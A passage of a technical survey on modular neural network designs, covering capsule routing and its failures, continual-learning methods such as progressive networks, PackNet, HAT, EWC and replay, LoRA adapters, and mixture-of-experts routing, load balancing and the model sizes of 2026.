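Paik and colleagues also found that after ten rounds of routing, nearly every lower capsule sent its whole output to one upper capsule. As in the worked example, a larger share pulls the result towards the vote, which increases the agreement and, in turn, the share. Ye, Li and Shen (2025), in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, proved that each round lowers a concave function of the shares. A concave function reaches its minimum at a corner of the permitted range, and here the corners are the cases where each part gives everything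 to one whole. A parse tree does need one parent for each part, but Paik and colleagues object that the procedure leaves no room for uncertainty about which parent is right.

### Dead capsules and the missing parse tree

A parse tree, if one existed, would be easiest to see in a network with several layers of capsules. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues looked for parse trees by training 121 architectures with up to eight layers of routing (*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, 2023). They closely examined one design with four layers of 16 capsules and a final layer of ten, training it ten times on digits.

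In a parse tree, a capsule for a part should be active only when that part is in the picture, but all 16 capsules in the lowest layer of these networks were active for every picture. A part should also be able to join different wholes in different pictures, but the routing in the middle layers hardly changed. Capsules in the second layer had about seven working capsules above them, but their routing varied only as much as it could with fewer than two. The routing varied more just below the final layer, where the digit labels directly determine what each capsule should represent. When Mitterreiter and colleagues rotated or skewed a picture, the lengths of the capsules' vectors changed as well as their directions, so the capsules did not separate presence from pose.

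Many capsules had also stopped working. On average, all 16 were alive in the first layer, 14.9 in the second, 7.0 in the third and 5.9 in the fourth. A dead capsule outputs nearly zero for every picture. It cannot recover, because the correction to its outgoing weights depends on the size of its output, and the correction to its output depends on the size of those weights. Once both are small, neither grows again. This is a form of routing collapse, a training failure in which a few modules receive nearly all the inputs and the others stop learning. Only the top layer avoids this, because the labels correct its output directly.

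Transformers avoid this failure because the attention weights on each token's inputs add up to one, so every token receives some input. In a capsule network, each lower capsule instead divides its output among the upper capsules, so an upper capsule may receive almost nothing.

Extra depth made capsule networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the best network with two routing layers scored 79%, compared with 69% for four layers and 43% for six. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that routing itself lowers accuracy and that equal shares work better. Their affNIST results support this, with equal shares scoring 92% and routing 88% in the best design. But on CIFAR-10, routing did as well as equal shares or better in all 21 designs they list, and in some deeper networks equal shares failed almost completely. Routing may therefore help somewhat on harder images, even though it builds no parse tree.

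These findings match what happened in module networks, where training on final answers alone let a "find" module do the work of a "filter" module. Designers hoped the capsules in the middle layers would learn to represent parts, but nothing in the training required this.

### Slow hardware and expensive layers

Another view is that capsules were never tested fairly. Barham and Isard (2019) describe their own difficulties with capsule research in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*. Accelerators, such as graphics processors, are fast mainly at the few operations for which engineers have written highly tuned programs, called kernels (not the grids of weights in a convolution). Capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but no tuned kernel for accelerators fitted them.

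Researchers could build the capsule operations out of standard ones, but Barham and Isard found that this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Researchers could also have a compiler generate a new kernel, but when Barham and Isard tried this on an ordinary convolution, one result was still eight times slower than it should have been after an hour's search. According to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of their convolutional network and a sixteenth of the parameters, yet it ran much more slowly and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. The case has become an example in a wider argument that the success of ideas in computing depends partly on hardware.

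Better software could recover some of the speed. In a Princeton course project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) generated custom kernels for CapsNet and trained it 2.2 times as fast. But part of the computational burden comes from the design, which has a separate table of weights for every pair of lower and upper capsules. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculated that the original CapsNet's routing layer has 1.5 million parameters for MNIST and would need 44 billion for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Faster kernels would not reduce the number of parameters, although later designs did so by using fewer capsules or sharing the tables.

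The best ImageNet accuracy that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find for any capsule network was 60.07%, when the leading networks scored about 90%. Slow hardware could account for much of that gap, because the leading networks were far larger and trained on far more data, but it can't explain the results of the small experiments. Paik and colleagues compared the same network with and without routing, so speed didn't affect the result. Gu and colleagues' convolutional networks beat capsule networks on digits, a task small enough to train capsules fully. Slow kernels also don't make capsules inactive or keep the routing static.

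Barham and Isard's account better explains why nobody repaired these faults. Mitterreiter and colleagues varied the size of their networks but tested only the original routing algorithm, and a better one might have emerged if experiments had required less computation. Researchers have since had some opportunity to find one, but reducing the computation has not yet made routing valuable. In *MSPCaps*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced the repeated rounds with a single step resembling attention and trained on one graphics card. Their large network reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10, better than the other capsule networks they compared it with, but it still reached 92.6% with the original routing. Six years earlier, Paik and colleagues had scored 93.4% with a larger convolutional network beneath a layer of capsules whose shares were all equal.

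### GLOM and the remaining uses

Hinton moved away from routing. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), he proposed a design called GLOM, motivated by a difficulty that capsules never overcame. Every picture has a different parse tree, but a network can't create a new group of neurons for each node, and setting aside a group for every possible node is wasteful.

In GLOM, each small region of the picture has several vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. Regions of the same nose should settle on the same vector at the level of parts, and all regions of the face should share a vector one level up. These islands of identical vectors are the nodes of the tree. GLOM therefore represents a nose through temporary agreement between regions, with no group of neurons permanently dedicated to noses. This might make a picture's structure easier to read, but there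 is no nose module that someone could remove or reuse.

Hinton presented GLOM as an idea without a working system, and Mitterreiter and colleagues noted two years later that nobody had implemented it. *Modern GLOM* (2026) revisits the idea and proposes encoding the hierarchy outside the network. The paper lists problems with encoding it inside, including the need to learn which whole each part belongs to and a collapse in which the vectors for different wholes become identical in the higher layers.

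Capsule papers still appear, mostly on specialised tasks. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that the number published each year had levelled off by 2022, although the number at leading conferences was still rising. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) uses the 2017 routing procedure to identify fruit in photographs, and *Enhancing Antimicrobial Molecule Prediction via Dynamic Routing Capsule Networks* (2025) uses it to search for new drugs. *Self-Supervised Learning for Pre-training Capsule Networks* (2025) deals with medical images, for which large labelled datasets are hard to obtain. A few groups have changed the hardware instead. *CapsBeam* (2025) runs a capsule network for ultrasound imaging on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular calculation. Even then, the designers first removed many of the network's weights and simplified the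 routing.

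## Separate parameters for each task in continual learning

Module networks and capsule networks divide the work within a single task. Some researchers in continual learning have instead divided networks between tasks, so that a network can learn a new task without losing the old ones. In continual learning, training data arrive in stages and the developer can't train on everything at once. The parts in these designs have clear boundaries because the training procedure records which parameters each task uses.

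### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem appears even in a model with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 2, and training from zero gives the weights (1, 1). Task B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with the correct answer 3. Because the second input in task B is zero, training on it changes only w₁, which rises from 1 to 3. The model now outputs 4 on task A instead of 2.

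The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, and gradient descent would find them if it trained on both examples together. Training on task B's example alone leaves w₂ unchanged. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this kind of failure in 1989, and researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each several times. The agent could earn at most 1 point per game, for playing at human level or better. With plain gradient descent, its total across all ten games stayed below 1, because learning one game destroyed its skill at the others.

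Giving each task its own weights prevents this. In the small example, a designer could freeze both weights after task A and add a third, v, which multiplies x₁ only during task B. Training would set v to 2, so the answer on task B would be 1 + 2 = 3, and the answer on task A would still be 2. But someone now has to specify when the model should use v.

### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, start with an ordinary network, which they call a column, and train it on the first task. For the second task they freeze the whole column and add a new one with random weights. Lateral connections carry the old column's features into the new one. In column k, each layer computes

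hₖ = f(Wₖgₖ + Uₖ₁g₁ + Uₖ₂g₂ + … + Uₖ,ₖ₋₁gₖ₋₁)

Here gⱼ is the output of the layer below in column j, Wₖ holds the weights within column k, Uₖⱼ holds the lateral weights from an earlier column j to column k, and f is a simple non-linear function. New columns have no connections back to old ones, so the answers on old tasks cannot change.

The lateral connections make the network grow quickly. If every layer has n units, each of the tables W and U has n² weights. The first column needs one table per layer, the second needs two and the tenth needs ten. For K tasks the total per layer is

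(1 + 2 + … + K) × n² = K(K + 1)/2 × n²

Ten tasks therefore need 55 times as many weights as one task, and a hundred need 5,050 times as many. Entirely separate networks would need only 10 and 100 times as many. Each column takes input from all the earlier ones, so running the newest means running them all. Rusu and colleagues acknowledge the quadratic growth but found that each added column used less of its capacity than the last, so a developer could probably prune many of the added weights.

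The transfer score was the average score during training, as a percentage of what a single new network achieved on the same game. On Atari games, four columns averaged 141%, against 133% for fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train all of an old network's weights on the new game. In 3D mazes, two columns averaged 491% and fine-tuning 235%. The medians for the mazes were only 115% and 112%, so a few mazes account for most of that gap. A control with a frozen first column of random weights averaged 185% in the mazes, which suggests some of the gain came from the extra units and not from anything learned earlier.

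### Several tasks inside one network

Later designs fit new tasks into a network of fixed size. PathNet, by Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017), has 10 or 20 small modules in each layer, and a path through the network may use only a few of them. The search for a good path starts with 64 random ones. In the simplest version, it trains two of them briefly, replaces the worse one with a copy of the better one, and makes small random changes to the copy. After many rounds, the paths converge. Fernando and colleagues then freeze the modules on the best path, reset all the others to random values, and start a new search for the second task. The new paths may include frozen modules.

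When each task was to tell two noisy digits apart, PathNet learned the second task in 167 rounds on average, compared with 195 from scratch and 229 with fine-tuning. On Atari games, PathNet learned 1.33 times as fast as a new network, and fine-tuning 1.16 times as fast. It is less clear that reusing modules caused PathNet's speedup, because in the digit experiments the speedup didn't correlate with how many of the first task's modules appeared in the second task's paths.

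PackNet, by Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), works with single weights. It relies on the fact that a trained network can usually lose many of its smallest weights with little harm. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. Set the smallest half of the weights to zero, and retrain the others briefly to recover the lost accuracy.
3. Freeze the weights that remain.
4. Train the zeroed weights on the next task, with the frozen ones also active, then prune and freeze again.

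Mallya and Lazebnik began with an image network of about 134 million weights, trained on ImageNet. Pruning freed 67 million of them. The second task kept about 17 million of these and the third about 13 million, which left 37 million for the fourth. The finished network took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks. Its error was higher than that of the separate networks on all four tasks: 29.3% compared with 28.4% on ImageNet, 25.7% with 22.6% on bird species, 18.1% with 14.0% on car models, and 10.1% with 8.7% on flowers. As tasks are added, only the record of which task first used each weight grows, but fewer weights remain free. The error on cars was 16.0% when cars were the first task added and 19.9% when they were the third.

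Deciding in advance how much space each task gets is wasteful if some tasks are easier than others. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, made the division learnable. Their method, HAT, gives each unit a gate for each task:

a = σ(s × e)

The number e is learned, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. During training s increases, which pushes every gate towards fully open or fully closed. When the next task begins, a weight between two units that earlier tasks used barely changes. A penalty discourages a task from opening gates to unused units, but it doesn't apply to units that earlier tasks used.

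Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets one after another, giving every method 7.1 million parameters. On their scale, 0 matches one network trained on all the tasks together, and −1 matches random guessing. HAT scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11, PathNet −0.17 and plain gradient descent −0.66. Progressive networks and PathNet cannot forget earlier tasks, so their negative scores came from learning poorly with a small, fixed share of the parameters.

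Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, went further and never trained the weights. They start with a large network of random weights and, for each task, learn only a mask that removes some of the connections. Because the weights are random, the developer can store the seed that generated them instead of the weights themselves. On ImageNet split into 100 tasks of ten classes each, the masks scored 89.6% and took up 195 MB, compared with 92.6% and about 10 GB for 100 separately trained networks.

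### What isolation costs

Most of these parts pass the removal test only if no later task depends on them. A developer can delete the newest column of a progressive network, or the newest weights in PackNet, without affecting earlier tasks. Deleting the first task's weights would damage all the later tasks, because they were trained to use its features. Supermasks are the exception, since deleting one doesn't affect the others. But this isolation limits what tasks can learn from one another. *ImpressLearn* (2022) says it prevents such learning entirely, which is slightly too strong, because Wortsman and colleagues improved results by starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones.

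Old tasks do not benefit from new ones in any of these designs, because freezing the parameters for a task prevents improvement as well as harm. If the tenth task teaches the network a better way to detect edges, the first task will still use the old way.

Capacity is another limit. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a design that avoids growth by training a column on each task, transferring what it has learned to a single shared network, and then reusing the column for the next task. This gives up the isolation, because the shared network can forget earlier tasks. *AdaHAT* (2026) makes a similar compromise by allowing small, controlled changes to the old tasks' weights. It found that this works better on long sequences than hard masks, which perform well until the free capacity is gone and very badly afterwards.

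The most serious restriction is that someone usually has to tell the network which task it is facing. A progressive network cannot choose a column for a new picture, and PackNet cannot choose a mask. Wortsman and colleagues found a partial solution. They blend all the masks, run the picture through the resulting network, and calculate which mask's share, if increased, would raise the output's confidence fastest. This worked on 2,500 versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels shuffled differently. It worked less well on more realistic tasks, where a network can be confident about a picture from the wrong task.

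### Penalties and replay

Two other remedies leave all the parameters shared. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered to an old task. While learning task B, the network minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much task A counts. With EWC, the Atari agent learned to play several games. Similar tasks shared weights throughout the network, while dissimilar ones used different weights in the early layers.

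In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally to task A. With λ and both values of F equal to 1, and half the squared error as the loss, EWC settles on the weights (2, 1), which give 3 on task A and 2 on task B. Each answer is wrong by 1, and changing λ would only shift the error from one task to the other. EWC misses the perfect solution (3, −1) because it penalizes changes to each weight separately, although raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount does not increase the error on task A.

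Replay is a simpler method, in which the developer keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. In the small example, this would lead straight to (3, −1). The store of old examples can be small. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained agents on 900 million frames of experience, and a store of 5 million frames led to only slightly more forgetting than one of 450 million.

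van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, compared the remedies in three settings. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) illustrates these with the ten digits, split into five pairs that the network learns one after another. In the first setting, the network receives the name of the pair and only has to choose between two digits. In the second it doesn't receive the name, but it only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. In the third it must choose among all ten digits. The table gives accuracies for a harder version, with 100 classes of small photographs in ten groups.

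| Method | Group known | Group unknown, position within group | Group unknown, all 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on each group in turn | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| A small separate network for each group | 76.8% | Not possible | Not possible |
| A random mask for each group | 69.9% | Not possible | Not possible |
| EWC | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
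| Joint training on everything | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

When the group is known, separate networks do about as well as EWC and replay, and van de Ven and colleagues argue that they are the baseline every other method should have to beat. When the group is unknown, only replay comes close to joint training. EWC can learn to tell 2 from 3 without forgetting how to tell 0 from 1, but it is never trained to tell 1 from 2. Replay stored a fifth of the training images in this experiment, which is a generous amount.

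Joint training did better than separate networks even when the group was known, though only by two points. But it doesn't always do better. Mallya and Lazebnik compared PackNet with a network that other researchers had trained jointly on ImageNet and Places365, a large set of scenes. PackNet's error was four points lower on ImageNet and 1.5 points higher on Places365. They attribute the joint network's higher error on ImageNet to the difficulty of finding a mix of the two datasets and training settings that suit both tasks.

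### Replay in large language models

Developers of large language models face the same problem whenever they train an existing model on new data. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) took a 405-million-parameter model already trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, and trained it on 200 billion tokens of German. In some runs they replaced part of the German with English text from the earlier training, keeping the total amount of training the same. The model's loss on English was 2.17 before the German training.

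| Share of old English text | Final loss on English | Final loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| New model trained on both from the start | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Making old text a quarter of the training mix removed nearly nine-tenths of the forgetting and raised the German loss by only 0.05. The average of the two losses then matched that of a new model trained on all 500 billion tokens, which took two and a half times as much training as the German stage. Ibrahim and colleagues got similar results with a 10-billion-parameter model when the new text was also English. DeepSeek used 30% replay when it trained an existing model on another 6 trillion tokens to improve its programming.

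Forgetting is therefore a weak reason for a company to divide up a model if it still has the training data. Mallya and Lazebnik justified PackNet partly by cases in which storage limits or legal rights make old data unavailable. Anyone who adapts another company's model still lacks access to the old data.

### LoRA

Adapters are the form of isolation that survived. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that a developer trains on top of a frozen model. In Salatiello's terms, it is a module that modifies a layer of the base model, often just by adding its own output to the layer's. The commonest kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. It replaces a table of weights W with

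W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W stays frozen, and training changes only B and A. If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 parameters each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the table. A hundred such adapters have 13.1 million parameters, fewer than the single table they modify. A progressive network with a hundred columns would need 5,050 tables of that size. LoRA can add so few parameters because the adapters have no lateral connections. Each adapter uses what the base model learned in pretraining but nothing that the other adapters have learned.

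An adapter is also easy to remove, because switching it off restores the base model exactly. Safety researchers have used similar removable parameters to confine dangerous knowledge, and other researchers have merged separately trained experts into one model. An adapter's reuse is more limited, since it generally works only with the base model it was trained on.

A low rank restricts what an adapter can learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming and mathematics. They found that LoRA at the usual ranks learned substantially less than full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, but damaged the models' other abilities less. The changes made by full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter allows. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that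 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the adapters covered all the layers, including the MLPs. It fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough, which they attribute to the small amount of information in each reward. The two results are compatible, because the first study's largest datasets had billions of tokens.

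LoRA prevents forgetting only if each task has its own adapter. A single adapter that stays on while it learns new facts changes the model's response to every input. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Jessy Lin and colleagues, measured how much a model forgot after learning new facts. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with the paper's own method, for the same amount of new learning. That method uses a model with a large table of memory slots. Each token reads only a few slots, and training updates only those that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. This resembles the masks in HAT, except that the model's lookup selects the parameters, so nobody has to specify the task.

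Companies that use adapters can usually identify the task easily. Apple said in 2024 that the language model on its phones, which has about 3 billion parameters, loads a different adapter of tens of megabytes for each kind of task, such as summarising. The app making the request determines the task. Similarly, a cloud provider knows which customer sent a request and which adapter belongs to that customer.

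Adapters also suit the hardware better than module networks, which often needed a different network for each question. S-LoRA, a system Ying Sheng and colleagues described in 2023, runs requests for different adapters through the frozen base model in one batch, and only the small multiplications by A and B differ between them. It keeps all the adapters in ordinary memory and copies those in use to the graphics processor, so one machine can serve thousands of adapters.

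## Mixture of experts: many parameters, few used at a time

A LoRA adapter adds a small module to a trained model. In a mixture of experts (MoE), the modules are part of the model from the start, and developers train them together with a router that activates a few of them for each token. Most of the largest open language models now use this design, though its inventors created it for a different purpose.

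### From specialists to cheap capacity

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton described the design in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Like the network that Jacobs and Jordan had trained on shapes and places, it had several small experts and a gating network that weighted each one. The researchers wanted each expert to handle its own part of the problem, and found that this depended on how they measured the error.

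Suppose the right answer is 2, one expert outputs 2, another outputs 0, and each has a weight of 0.5. The blended output is 1. Training that corrects the blend pushes both experts upwards, including the one that was already right. The experts learn to compensate for each other's errors, and none is much use alone. Jacobs and colleagues instead minimised

L = −log Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

Here d is the right answer, oᵢ is the output of expert i and αᵢ is its weight. This loss compares each expert's output with the right answer separately. In the example, the first expert's output does not change. The second expert's output moves towards 2 at 12% of full strength, because 12% is the probability that the second expert accounts for the answer. The gating network also shifts weight to the first expert, which then learns more from similar examples.

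These mixtures learned to tell four vowels apart as accurately as ordinary networks did, with about half as many passes through the data. The experts did not always divide a task as people might expect. At around the same time, John Hampshire and Alex Waibel trained six experts on speech from six Japanese speakers. Five speakers each got an expert, but the system handled the sixth, a man, by blending the experts for three other men.

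These early mixtures ran every expert on every input, so they saved no computation. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google placed a large set of experts between two recurrent layers and ran only a few at a time, so that the model could store far more parameters than it used on each word. With 4,096 experts, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) was 24% lower than in a network that used the same compute per word. On a larger collection of news text, the gains continued up to 65,536 experts and partly reversed at 131,072.

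Google researchers later applied the idea to transformers, replacing the MLP in some or all of the blocks with experts, each a small MLP. The attention layers are unchanged, and every token passes through them.

### One token through four experts

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give the standard calculation. For a token represented by the vector x, the router multiplies x by a table of learned weights to get a raw score sᵢ for each expert, and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula that Jacobs and Jordan's gating network used:

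pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

It then selects the k experts with the highest probabilities. If K is the set of selected experts and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the experts in K

A mixture-of-experts layer computes the weighted sum that Ruder and colleagues use for modular networks in general, with most of the weights set to zero. In an example with invented numbers, the token is x = (1, 2), there are four experts, and k, the number of experts used for each token, is 2.

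| | Router weights | Raw score | Probability | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.644 | (3, 1) |
| Expert 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.237 | (−1, 2) |
| Expert 3 | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | Not computed |
| Expert 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.032 | Not computed |

The output is 0.644 × (3, 1) + 0.237 × (−1, 2) = (1.695, 1.118), which the block adds to the token's residual stream. Many models first rescale the selected probabilities so they add up to one. The next token may go to a different pair of experts, and every MoE layer selects experts anew for each token.

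The selection is hard routing, which plain gradient descent cannot train, but the router can still learn through the weights. A small change in p₁ changes the output, so the router learns whether to give expert 1 more or less weight. It doesn't learn how well expert 3 would have done, because expert 3 never ran.

### Routing collapse and the balancing loss

In the early mixtures, an expert's small lead tended to grow, which produced the specialists Jacobs and colleagues wanted. When only a few experts run at a time, the same feedback can ruin the layer. An expert that happens to start slightly better receives more tokens, improves faster and then receives even more, while experts that receive no tokens don't learn. This problem, called routing collapse, also left capsule networks with dead capsules.

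Shazeer and colleagues measured the effect of balancing the load across experts. Without balancing, the busiest expert received almost 18 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8. When they added terms to the loss that penalised uneven use, the busiest expert received 1.14 times the average and perplexity fell to 35.6.

Most later models use a simpler penalty, which Wang and colleagues write as

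L_balance = n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. The developer multiplies the penalty by a small constant and adds the result to the ordinary loss. With four experts and one expert per token, perfect balance makes every fᵢ and Pᵢ equal to 1/4, and the penalty is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If every token goes to expert 1, with an average probability of 0.7, the penalty is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. The fractions fᵢ come from counting tokens, so they have no useful gradient, but the probabilities Pᵢ do. The penalty pushes down each expert's probability in proportion to how many tokens that expert already receives.

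Some systems also set a hard limit on how many tokens each expert can process. If 800 tokens are divided among four experts, the average load is 200, and a capacity factor of 1.25 allows each expert 250. Any tokens over an expert's limit skip the layer, and the residual stream carries them on unchanged.

### Smaller experts and gentler balancing

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made two changes in 2024 that many developers have since copied. The first was to split each expert into smaller ones and activate more of them. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four equal parts and choosing 8 of the resulting 64 takes the same amount of computation but allows more than 4.4 billion combinations. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists later DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models among those that adopted small experts.

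The second change was the shared expert, which runs on every token. DeepSeek's researchers reasoned that balanced experts would each have to learn the same common knowledge, such as basic grammar, and that storing it once would let the other experts learn less common material. Not everyone agrees that a shared expert is necessary, and Meta's largest open model does not have one.

The balancing loss pulls the router away from the choices that best predict the text, so DeepSeek replaced most of it with a bias for each expert. The router adds the bias when it selects experts but ignores it when it weights their outputs. After each training step, the bias rises slightly for an expert with too few tokens and falls for one with too many. In the four-expert example, suppose overloaded expert 2 has a bias of −0.1 and underused expert 3 has a bias of +0.1. Expert 3's adjusted score is then 0.187 and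 expert 2's is 0.137, so the router selects expert 3 instead, but still weights its output by its unadjusted score of 0.087.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps these biases and adds a slight balancing loss within each sequence of text. In the first few blocks, it replaces learned routing with a hash function, a fixed formula that assigns experts by the token's identity, so the token "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or loans.

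Researchers are still refining how to set the biases. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, calculates each adjustment from the distribution of the margins between routing scores. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows how to compute this exactly across a large batch without sending more data between chips as the number of tokens grows. It also reports that feeding load errors directly into the router's gradients balanced the experts better than the standard loss did, at comparable quality. The experiments used one model size and one random seed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

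### Why balance works against specialists in a subject

Suppose a chip is training on a small batch of legal documents, and one of its four experts has become a good legal specialist. The best router would send every token to that expert. But then f₁ is 1 and the penalty is 2.8, the same as if the router had collapsed. Nothing in the calculation distinguishes the two cases, so the penalty pushes the legal text towards the other three experts.

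Real batches have this problem because developers often compute the penalty separately on each chip, to avoid sending statistics between chips. Each chip may hold only a few documents at a time. Wang and colleagues found that this pushes the router to spread the tokens of one document over many experts. When they tried to make each document use a limited group of experts, this conflicted with the penalty and training became unstable. They fixed this by computing the penalty over many chips. An expert that specializes in legal text can then process many tokens from legal documents and few or none from others, as long as its total load is about average.

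Balancing over a larger batch reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Some subjects are more common than others, so a single expert for English would always be overloaded and one for a rare language would always be underused. The conflict also arises when people use the model. If most of a provider's customers ask for code during working hours, a model with code specialists would overload a few chips and leave the rest idle. DeepSeek-V4's slight loss within each sequence discourages the model from using only a small set of experts for a long document on one subject.

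An expert that responds to something found in all text, such as punctuation, is much easier to keep in regular use, and Wang and colleagues report that experts in standard mixtures often specialise in such features. A developer who wanted experts in law or biology would therefore have to work against a training procedure designed to spread work evenly across chips.

### What the savings cost

Using only some of the parameters for each token saves a lot of compute. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, not counting the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, so it performs about 208 billion operations per token. Using every parameter would take 5.6 trillion, about 27 times as many.

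The extra stored parameters improve the model. Wang and colleagues trained a mixture and a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Both had 1 billion active parameters and were trained on the same 130 billion tokens of text, but the mixture stored 14 billion parameters in total. The mixture scored 37.5% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and the dense model scored 33.0%. On a set of nine multiple-choice tests, the mixture scored 60.1% and the dense model 54.1%. A dense model with 14 billion parameters might well have beaten both, but it would have needed about 14 times the compute per token.

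This design needs a lot of memory because the router may send the next token to any expert, so all of them have to be loaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte. Even the smaller size requires at least eight graphics processors with 192 gigabytes each, before counting working memory. The parameters active for one token would need only 52 gigabytes and would fit on a single processor.

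Because the experts are spread over many chips, the system also has to send each token's vector to the chips that hold its experts, and then collect the results, in every MoE layer. In DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, the vector has 7,168 numbers, and each token uses eight routed experts in each of 58 MoE layers. If all the experts are on other chips, the token's own chip sends 8 × 7,168 × 58, or about 3.3 million, numbers and receives as many back. DeepSeek reduced this traffic by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. In V4, it removed the limit and redesigned how the work is divided between machines.

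Another solution is to compress the vectors before sending them. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of published model designs, describes an NVIDIA model that shrinks each vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before the routed experts process it. Each token uses 22 of the 512 routed experts, but this requires sending only about as much data as using five or six experts at full width. The router still uses the full vector to choose the experts.

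The layer can't finish until its busiest chip does, and balancing over a whole batch still leaves short bursts of uneven load. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* describes how Kimi K3 handles these bursts by making temporary copies of overloaded experts on other chips while the model runs.

These drawbacks matter least for a company with many users. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, each routed expert handles on average one token in 56. Reading an expert's weights from memory takes as long for one token as for a hundred, so an efficient system needs thousands of tokens in progress at once. A person running the model alone still needs enough memory for all the experts, but has too few tokens to use them efficiently. Mixtures therefore suit large data centres much better than laptops or phones.

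### Which models are mixtures in late 2026

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its design is public. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among these models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Amazon's Ergo scored highest among the American ones. Both are mixtures of experts. The table gives their parameter counts and those of other prominent open models. Most of the figures come from Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, and those for Ergo come from *Ergo*, the software directory TrustList's summary of Amazon's announcement.

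| Model | Developer | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% |
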